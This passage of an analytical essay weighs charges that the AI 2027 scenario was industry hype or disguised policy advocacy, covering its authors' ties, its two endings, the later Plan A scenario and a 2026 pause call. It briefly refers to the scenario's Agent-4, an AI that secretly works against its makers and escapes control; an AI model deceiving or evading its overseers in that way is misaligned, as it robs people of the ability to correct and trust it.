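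His refusal is still strong evidence of his motives, because he expected to lose the money when he made it. But he kept the equity, so he may have had a financial interest in OpenAI's success when he wrote AI 2027. Gyges raised this possibility but called it very weak evidence compared with the rest of his history with the company.

Kokotajlo's actions in the month AI 2027 appeared also count against the idea that he was helping OpenAI raise money. On 11 April 2025, eight days after publication, he and eleven other former employees asked to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Fortune (2025) reported that the brief included a declaration in which one of them, Todor Markov, called Altman "a person of low integrity". Less than two weeks later, according to Fortune, Kokotajlo also signed an open letter opposing OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company, a change that its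 investors wanted.

None of this fully answers Gyges, who never doubted Kokotajlo's sincerity. In his stated reason for resigning, Kokotajlo assumed that AGI is coming and that OpenAI may be the company to build it. He could reject OpenAI's behavior and still share its view of the future.

### Were the authors biased?

The charge of hype combines claims about the authors' motives, the content of the story and its consequences. A commenter under *AI 2027 Response Followup*, in which Gyges answered objections, thought the predictions might well work as propaganda for OpenAI, but said they would have much the same effect if someone had written them in a sealed box. Claims about motives and consequences need different evidence, such as Kokotajlo's career for why he wrote the forecast and investment data for what investors did with it.

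A critic would need evidence such as a grant or a contract to show that the industry paid for AI 2027. Nobody seems to have produced any, and Gyges doesn't believe that OpenAI paid anyone to write it.

Bias is harder to rule out. The best evidence for it would be that the authors' views changed after they joined AI companies, but most of the evidence is against this. Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like* in 2021, before he joined OpenAI. Someone who knew him at the time wrote in reply to Gyges that Kokotajlo already held broadly similar views, and that most of the main authors had never worked for a company trying to build AGI. Lifland says he wrote most of the first version.

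Gyges answered that Kokotajlo's general view might be older than his job, but that the details of *AI 2027* probably weren't. The scenario follows a single company that races ahead by automating its own research, and the scenario relies on benchmarks to measure how useful AI will be. Gyges thinks people absorb these ideas at OpenAI, and *AI 2027* lists "experience at OpenAI" among the things that informed it. But Gyges also says that OpenAI has set the agenda for the field, and that more people outside the company than inside it may believe OpenAI's story. If so, Kokotajlo could have picked up the same ideas without working there.

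The group now depends more on the industry's own evidence than it did in 2025. When it moved its forecast for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027, it relied heavily on METR's study of Anthropic and on surveys of the company's staff. Anthropic benefits if people believe its models are improving quickly. *Against credulous AI hype* makes a similar complaint about another writer, who had repeated Anthropic's claims about an unreleased model shortly before the company planned to go public. This objection applies more to the November 2026 forecast than to the original scenario, which used mostly public data.

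### Does the content suit the industry?

The text supports much of this charge. *AI 2027* predicts that AGI is close, that whoever has the most computing power will win, and that the leader will stay ahead, all of which OpenAI would like people to believe. In one scene, technology industry leaders advising the president warn him that nationalising OpenBrain would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs", and he takes their advice.

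Gyges argued that AI 2027 answers every open question the way OpenAI would prefer, and that this was unlikely to have happened by chance. But the answers aren't independent. Someone who expects AI to improve very quickly will also tend to expect high revenue, useful benchmarks and an interested government, so that one belief could produce most of the pattern without any loyalty to OpenAI. AI 2027 also gives the answer OpenAI would like least to the question that matters most to the plot, which is whether the company can control what it builds.

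The scenario's record is mixed on the predictions that would please investors. Its revenue forecast for 2025 was among its most accurate, but its largest clear error was giving OpenBrain a long lead. Gyges was right to be suspicious of that assumption, the one that would most help a company persuade investors to choose it over a competitor.

The companies had also been making similar predictions on their own. *AI 2027* notes that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. In 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that a model which could pass for a well-educated person in an hour's conversation "could happen in two or three years", according to a comment under *The case for AGI by 2030*. Such a model would be far less capable than a superintelligence, but his date is close to the one in *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that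 such statements "might in fact be a lot of marketing hype", but said many researchers inside and outside the companies believed them.

A prediction can suit an industry and still be true. A doctor who correctly predicts an epidemic helps vaccine makers, for example. AI 2027 fits the interests of AI companies, which is a reason to check its assumptions carefully but can't show that they are false.

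### Did it raise money or weaken regulation?

The claim about consequences is the most serious and has the least evidence. A critic could support it by naming a company that showed AI 2027 to investors, an investor who gave it as a reason for buying shares, or a lobbyist who used it to argue against a law. Neither Gyges nor Marcus names one, and no documented case seems to have emerged since. Pitches to investors are usually private, so the lack of examples proves little about fundraising. It is better evidence about lobbying, because hearings, letters and public campaigns leave a record.

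OpenAI announced the $40 billion funding round on 31 March 2025, three days before AI 2027 was published, so the scenario can't have persuaded investors to agree to it. OpenAI's value rose from $300 billion that spring to an estimated $852 billion in 2026, a figure quoted by a commenter on Second Thoughts. But one of AI 2027's graders said in the same discussion that revenue was running ahead of the scenario. Investors could see that customers were paying without reading a scenario about 2027. AI 2027 may have added to their enthusiasm, but nobody has found a way to measure how much.

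The evidence on regulation is just as indirect. In May 2025, a month after AI 2027 came out, the US House of Representatives passed a moratorium on state AI regulation. LawAI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* describes it as a ban on enforcing virtually any such law, though its exact scope was disputed. Congress later dropped it from the bill, and Republicans tried again in November. Blaming AI 2027 for this would require evidence that the moratorium's supporters used the scenario, and the timing alone is not enough.

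By the summer of 2026 the government was interfering more with the leading companies. According to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026), Anthropic in effect had to withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June under pressure from the Trump administration, which cited security. OpenAI had to work closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol later that month. In July the administration was finalising a framework under which companies would submit advanced models before release, and Fortune noted that the companies lost time and money in such episodes. Marcus had expected talk of imminent AGI to give the companies more political power. They may have gained influence in other ways, but they were not free to release their models as they chose.

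### The opposite complaint

People who favour light regulation have complained about the same kind of forecast for nearly the opposite reason. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote in August 2025 that the "doomer" predictions of a rapid takeoff had been wrong. He argued that the leading models were at similar levels, whereas the predictions were that one model would improve itself and leave the rest behind. That October he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when companies shape the rules in their own favour. He was attacking a type of forecast and a particular company, not AI 2027 specifically.

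Sacks was right that the leading companies were close together, unlike those in AI 2027. His confidence that AI wasn't speeding up its own development looks less justified since METR's report on Anthropic in November 2026. He also had a policy to defend, so his complaint deserves as much suspicion as Gyges showed toward Kokotajlo.

Marcus and Sacks disagree about regulation, but both say that frightening forecasts help AI companies. Marcus thinks the fear attracts investors. Sacks thinks it produces rules that established companies can afford and start-ups can't. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made a similar argument in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), using a comparison from the economist Bruce Yandle. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported them because the bans were good for their business. Andreessen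 said that campaigns for AI regulation had both kinds of supporter. If the comparison fits, Kokotajlo is one of the Baptists, since he risked most of his family's wealth for the right to criticise the company he had left.

Both complaints can be true if they concern different readers. AI 2027 may make an investor want to buy shares in the leading company and a legislator want to restrain that company. The complaints conflict when they are about the overall effect on regulation, because AI 2027 can't have made the rules for the leading companies both weaker and stricter. So far, neither side has shown that it had either effect.

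They could also both be right about a rule that restricts AI and enriches the leading company, such as the one in the slowdown ending. There, the president uses emergency powers to combine the remaining American projects so that there is time for safer research without losing to China. According to the 80,000 Hours video, this gives OpenBrain access to half of the world's computing power for AI. An official could read this as a case for government control of AI, and OpenBrain's shareholders could also welcome it. AI 2027 says its authors don't endorse many of the choices in either ending, but it doesn't say whether this is one of them.

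## The charge of policy advocacy presented as prediction

The charge that AI 2027 presents policy advocacy as prediction could be true even if the forecast is accurate. The obvious place to look for a hidden policy recommendation is the point where readers choose an ending, because in one of the endings the government intervenes and people survive.

### What the government does

In *AI 2027* the American government is deeply involved before the story splits. In August 2027 the White House tightens its restrictions on chip exports, wiretaps OpenBrain's employees and catches the last Chinese spy. It also prepares for the possibility that America's lead shrinks, in which case it could use the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president power over private industry, to take other companies' data centres for OpenBrain. The Pentagon draws up a plan for attacking Chinese data centres.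 A much smaller group plans for an AI that goes rogue, and agrees with OpenBrain on an emergency shutdown system.

Diplomats also consider an arms control treaty for AI. They think that large data centres would be hard to hide and that nuclear treaties offer a starting point. But most officials would rather widen America's lead. China has less computing power and fears losing, so it wants a treaty, but its overtures "lead nowhere".

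In October, after the leak, European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and China joins them. Researchers ask the new oversight committee to stop using Agent-4. Their opponents answer that slowing down would give up America's lead unless the government sabotages the Chinese project or negotiates a last-minute treaty, both of which seem extreme to them.

In the race ending, the committee accepts some quick fixes and continues. In the slowdown ending, it stops Agent-4 and brings in outside oversight, and the president carries out the plan to give OpenBrain the other companies' data centres.

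AI 2027 would be an odd way to promote a policy. In its slowdown ending, disaster is averted by concentrating AI in the company that has just lost control of its own model, and AI 2027 describes concentration of power as one of that ending's problems. The treaty, which the group recommended fifteen months later, gets one paragraph before some of the characters dismiss it.

### The green button and the red button

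The AI 2027 website offers the slowdown ending behind a green button and the race ending behind a red one. The best-developed argument that this makes AI 2027 advocacy comes from a forum commenter who approved of it. The commenter, who was probably Green-Lowe, called the main text "an advocacy document" in the discussion of one of Green-Lowe's posts. In *Please Donate to CAIP (Post 1 of 7 on AI Governance)*, Green-Lowe introduces himself as executive director of the Center for AI Policy, which openly urges Congress to pass strong AI safety laws.

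The commenter argued that the story's structure outweighs the disclaimer, because putting a good ending behind a green button and a bad one behind a red button pushes readers to want the White House to centralise computing power and bring in outside oversight. The story is also concrete enough for a particular official, such as the vice president, to picture himself taking those steps. The commenter wished more researchers would work this way, putting the story first and the research on a secondary page.

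If Green-Lowe wrote the comment, he had a reason to count AI 2027 as advocacy, since its fame and success would then support his own argument. He was replying to someone who credited that success to its research. His series of posts, *An Activist View of AI Governance*, argues that people who worry about AI should move money from research to advocacy, and he began it when his organisation was about a month from closing for lack of funds.

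His point about structure is still a good one. The two endings look like the results of an experiment that changed one vote, but *AI 2027* made up both results. Someone who doubts that a single vote could matter so much has no way to check. AI Futures Project's launch announcement, *Our first project*, made the contrast starker by telling readers that one branch ends in AI takeover and the other in "utopia (sort of)".

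The authors reply that they wrote the race ending first without aiming at it, added the more hopeful slowdown ending later, and recommend neither as a roadmap. This is a better defence of the race ending than of the two together. They wrote the slowdown ending by asking what would most likely leave people in control, so they chose the outcome first and then looked for a route to it. Their statement that they weren't trying to reach any particular ending can therefore apply only to the race ending.

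Still, they don't seem to want what happens in the green ending. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), summed up the likely outcome in AI 2027 as "oligarchy or extinction", which makes the green ending the oligarchy. The group's blog has a set of lettered plans for AGI. AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* also calls Plan C "slowdown" and Plan D "race". The group recommends Plan A.

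The commenter was right that the format steers readers. It steers them towards slowing down, which the authors say they prefer, but also towards putting one government-backed company in charge, which the authors don't want. A group that had designed the story to promote its own policy would probably have written the green ending differently.

### The authors' politics

Thomas Larsen's background gives the charge some support. He was chief executive of the Center for AI Policy when it was announced, and Green-Lowe was its legislative director. The center wanted the US government to have a "stop button for AI". Its draft law would have set up a federal authority to monitor hardware and license advanced AI systems, with emergency powers to shut down frontier development. The founders thought governments would probably have to prevent unsafe AI development for several years.

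Some of this resembles the plot of AI 2027, where officials agree on an emergency shutdown system and the outcome depends on whether a committee decides to stop. Larsen may well have influenced those scenes. But Lifland says he wrote most of the first version, and in the race ending the shutdown system saves nobody, which does little to promote the idea of having one.

Money could also bias the AI Futures Project. Its first funds came from Lightspeed Grants and private donors, and it also asks for donations. Its donors probably worry about AI already, so it has some reason not to sound reassuring. But in December 2025 it published later forecast dates, even though a donor who wanted alarm would have preferred the old ones.

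In comments on the AI Futures Project's blog, Kokotajlo said the group's first priority is being correct and its second is explaining its ideas clearly and engagingly to a wide audience. He called targeting powerful groups "maybe third priority". The group talks to people in government and to partisans on both sides, he said, but this isn't its main work.

A hardware engineer who doesn't believe the scenario told Kokotajlo that his behaviour didn't match his message. The engineer argued that if Kokotajlo really thought there might be so little time, he should be forming an advocacy organisation and getting his followers to call Congress. Kokotajlo answered that his skill is predicting the future and that other people would probably do advocacy better. He felt he was in a double bind, because some critics called him an extremist who was overreacting while this one said he wasn't radical enough.

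The exchange is useful evidence because the engineer described what a campaign would look like, and the group wasn't running one. It had no bill to pass or members to mobilise, but its advice to readers shows that it cared what they did.

### What the group told readers to do

AI Futures Project's *What you can do about AI 2027* begins by warning that "We may only have 2 years left before humanity's fate is sealed!" It asks readers to act urgently but without certainty, and not to do anything that common-sense ethics would condemn. It then describes a world that is ready for AGI. In that world, companies disclose what their internal models can do and publish detailed arguments that these models won't cause a catastrophe. If an argument is too weak, the company holds back the model. Neither a chief executive nor a president can use AI to seize power. The United States and China coordinate,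 slowing development if safety requires it, and use inspectors and checks built into the chips so that neither has to trust the other.

Much of the AI Futures Project's advice is about careers and reading, but the group also recommends policy advocacy as a job, says organised public advocacy may play an important role, and suggests donations, including to itself. It was therefore making recommendations to readers of AI 2027 well before Plan A, though on a separate page.

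One sentence there is awkward for a group whose stated goal was predictive accuracy. It says that the authors depicted AGI in 2027 because they thought it plausible and because "society isn't acting with anywhere near the appropriate urgency". The second reason concerns the effect on readers, which shouldn't influence a forecaster's choice of date. Read more charitably, the sentence explains why they wrote about such an early arrival at all. The same page also puts the team's medians at 2028 to 2032, and its writer gives AGI by 2027 a chance of only 15–20%, so readers are unlikely to conclude that the group was sure of 2027. Even so, the sentence is the best evidence that the authors' wish to change behaviour affected how they presented the forecast.

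### Vance and the question of a pause

In May 2025 Vance and Ross Douthat, a *New York Times* columnist who had recently interviewed Kokotajlo, talked about Kokotajlo's work. Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. He worried that China might not pause, and that Americans would then be enslaved to AI under Chinese control.

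On one reading, the story fed the race. Vance gave almost the same reason for not pausing that OpenBrain's leaders give in the scenario, where China is two months behind and a pause could hand it the lead. Marcus had argued that the plot would help hawks in the United States and China, and it contains plenty of material for both. An American could conclude from the stolen weights that the country needs better security and more chips. In the scenario, Washington also ignores offers of a treaty while the Pentagon plans strikes on data centres, which could convince a Chinese official that China needs to catch up.

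The other reading is that AI 2027 made a pause thinkable. The vice president, whose government wanted to win the AI race, took a question about stopping seriously and didn't rule it out. He doubted that China would stop, a specific objection that an agreement with inspections could, at least in principle, address.

Neither reading has much evidence. Two months before AI 2027 came out, Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future, so he was already worried about falling behind. We also don't know how he would have answered Douthat if he hadn't read the scenario. Showing influence would require an official who changed position and named AI 2027 as a reason.

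Readers' conclusions probably depend on whether they believe that Agent-4 would secretly work against its makers. If they do, winning the race is worthless because the AI would be the real winner. If they think companies will manage to control their AIs, the rest of the plot describes a narrow lead over a determined rival, and the sensible response is to speed up. AI 2027 surely wasn't meant to encourage that response, but its story supports it for anyone who rejects this one premise.

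AI 2027 seems to have increased its authors' access to politicians more than it advanced any policy. In *AI 2040 Plan A thread*, a forum user guessed that politicians' staff read these scenarios and that the authors' higher standing makes politicians more likely to ask them for advice. The same user thought Senator Bernie Sanders would have been less likely to interview Kokotajlo if he hadn't written AI 2027. Another user couldn't tell who the scenarios were for, thinking that ordinary politicians would find much of the material too strange.

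### AI 2040: Plan A

*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) describes Plan A, the second big scenario from the group behind *AI 2027*, as "a recommendation, *not* a prediction". Plan A uses the same format as *AI 2027*, so it shows what the group's advocacy looks like.

| Feature | AI 2027 | AI 2040: Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Published | April 2025 | July 2026 |
| Label | Prediction | Recommendation |
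| Named authors | Five, including Alexander | Six, without Alexander |
| American government | Acts as the authors expect | Makes only good decisions |
| Relations with China | Arms race | Joint, inspected control of AI |
| Who builds the best AI | One dominant company | Several companies in several countries |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | 2040, instead of 2030 without the plan |
| Supplements | Five | More than a dozen |

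The fourth row shows the biggest change in method. Alexander explains that in Plan A America is wise because the authors decided it would be, while every other country behaves believably and tries to thwart America when it has a reason to. AI 2027 doesn't assume that anyone is wise. Its White House placates voters, ignores a treaty and is repeatedly surprised by its own technology, because that is what the authors expected, not how they think a government ought to behave.

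The deal with China depends on controlling chips. Only a few companies can design or make advanced AI chips, so the two governments tell them to sell only to licensed customers. The governments then trace existing chips through sales records and large data centres' electricity use, and move them to sites that the other side's inspectors can visit. The authors estimate that this would find 98.5% of the chips. They assume that China hides the other 1.5% and uses it to train a dangerous military AI, and calculate that this secret project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

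That calculation is one reason the plan doesn't simply ban advanced AI. Treaties also break down, and Alexander points to the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years. Better chips would also eventually let a small hidden project do what now takes a huge data centre. So the two countries raise a shared limit on AI abilities together, stop in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human minds, and use those AIs to work on alignment. Around 2040, once they are confident in the results, they give AIs the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows.

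Plan A also depends on forecasts that China would agree, that inspectors could find the chips and that the secret project would be slow. Tóth Csaba, a reader commenting under the announcement by Kokotajlo and colleagues, doubted the plan's apparent assumption that by 2028 American leaders will see AI and China as a single problem, as people in AI safety do. He thought a government that really believed in superintelligence would be more likely to take over the companies than to regulate them.

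According to Astral Codex Ten, the group moved Plan A's material on dividing up the galaxies out of the main text because policymakers might find it weird. It made no such effort in AI 2027, where the race ending closes with engineered pets in front of screens. But the group didn't change Plan A's main proposal to suit the politics of the day. Kokotajlo said in Axios' *First look* that it was still good to recommend the right thing "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen".

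Plan A only partly supports the charge that AI 2027 was the opening move in a campaign. The authors had promised recommendations from the start, and the box saying that the slowdown ending is not a recommendation links to an op-ed for readers who want "a taste" of them. They clearly expected the forecast to prepare people for a policy. But they also said the policy would be quite different from anything in AI 2027, and it was. Readers who took the slowdown ending as a model would have expected a plan that concentrates AI in one American company, whereas Plan A spreads it across companies and countries and, according to Kokotajlo, would make AI companies transparent about everything except their model weights.

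### The call for a pause in November 2026

The group's post of 10 November combines its forecast with a policy recommendation. Lifland and colleagues write that if a superhuman AI researcher is coming in 2027, it is "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow frontier AI development. Ideally, they say, the whole industry would pause first and an international agreement would follow. They argue that companies are not on track to align such a system, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would be extremely dangerous. They add that China could probably steal the training recipe.

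Plan A's timetable may help explain why they want the companies to stop first. Alexander wrote in July that the technology for inspecting data centres would take one or two years to get ready, which means mid-2027 at the earliest. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, inspections may start too late.

"Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All" states its recommendation openly near the top, so the advocacy isn't disguised. The worry is that wanting a pause gives people a reason to find that time is short. The title adds to this worry because it is more confident than the text and leaves out the main condition. But the group already wanted a slowdown in August, a month after it published Plan A, and its forecasts then were much milder. If the wish for a pause were driving the dates, the August dates should have been alarming too.

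The recommendation also doesn't follow from the forecast alone. Someone who accepts the date but trusts companies to align their AI might want America to go faster. The case for pausing depends on the claim about alignment, which is much harder to score than a date.

### Predictions that change what they predict

A public prediction can help make itself true. The sociologist Robert Merton, who introduced the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948, gave the example of a sound bank that fails because its customers hear that it is failing and withdraw their money. A prediction can also help prevent the outcome it describes. If a health agency forecasts a severe epidemic and people stay home in response, the epidemic may be mild.

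AI 2027 could help cause the race it predicts, or help prevent it. If officials in Washington and Beijing each become convinced that the other will race, both will race. If they become convinced that racing ends in disaster, they may slow down, and the scenario will be wrong because people believed it. The authors deny hoping for a race, but the forecast could still help cause one.

*AI 2027* mentions that ideas from science fiction seem to find their way into the behaviour of real AIs, because the models learn from human writing. It is itself a widely read story about an AI that deceives its makers, and it is available online for future models to learn from. One document among so many may make no difference to how those models behave, but if the remark is right, an effect is possible.

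A warning that works is hard to score. Suppose that the chance of an AI takeover is 60% if nobody slows down and 10% if governments do. Suppose also that a more alarming warning makes a slowdown likelier, and, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the chance of a slowdown equals the published probability of takeover, *p*. The real chance of takeover is then:

0.6 × (1 − *p*) + 0.1 × *p* = 0.6 − 0.5*p*

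A group that publishes 60% lowers the real chance to 30%, and will seem to have overstated the danger by a factor of two. Publishing 40% would be accurate (0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4), but the group would have to guess how people will react. The simplest solution is to publish the two conditional figures, 60% without a slowdown and 10% with one, because these stay correct however people respond.

The phrase "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown" makes the November forecast conditional in this way. If companies continue at full speed through 2027 and no superhuman AI researcher appears, that will count against the group. If there is a substantial slowdown, the group can't be faulted for missing the date, but it also can't claim to have been right.

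For this to work, people have to agree on what "substantial" means. A year-long halt across the industry should excuse a miss and a two-week pause at one company shouldn't, but many cases fall between these. One solution would be to add the length of any industry-wide pause to the deadline. A three-month pause by the leading companies, for example, would move the test from the end of December 2027 to the end of March 2028. The group could also publish a separate forecast of how likely a slowdown is.

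### The climate panel's rule

Climate scientists faced the same mixture of prediction and policy long before AI forecasters did. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research for governments, requires its reports to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. It follows this rule largely by making conditional statements. In 2018, for example, it reported that limiting global warming to 1.5°C would require carbon dioxide emissions to fall by about 45% between 2010 and 2030, but it left governments to decide whether to make those cuts.

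AI 2027 nearly follows this rule. It describes what might happen after each of two choices and says neither branch is a roadmap. It breaks the rule where it calls slowing down the better choice, and arguably in the colours of the buttons for choosing a branch. The climate panel would also have been unlikely to offer only two futures, one of them extinction. Plan A, the November post and the advice to readers all openly prescribe policy, so the rule would exclude them.

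A report can follow the rule and still alarm people. Campaigners and newspapers turned the panel's 2018 findings into a claim that the world had 12 years to save itself, much as readers of AI 2027 treated its most likely year as a deadline.

The rule would also have a drawback in AI. The climate panel can leave recommendations to others because ministries and campaign groups have spent decades developing them. Alexander defended Plan A by arguing that nobody has a plan for superintelligence, and that governments in a crisis tend to adopt whatever plan is ready. If he is right, a forecaster who kept quiet about policy might leave governments without a plan when a crisis comes.

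But the scientists who estimate future warming for the panel don't also negotiate the treaty. At the AI Futures Project, the people who estimate when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive also want companies to stop building one. Careful labelling can't remove that overlap, so readers who want a date from someone with no stake in the pause have to look elsewhere.
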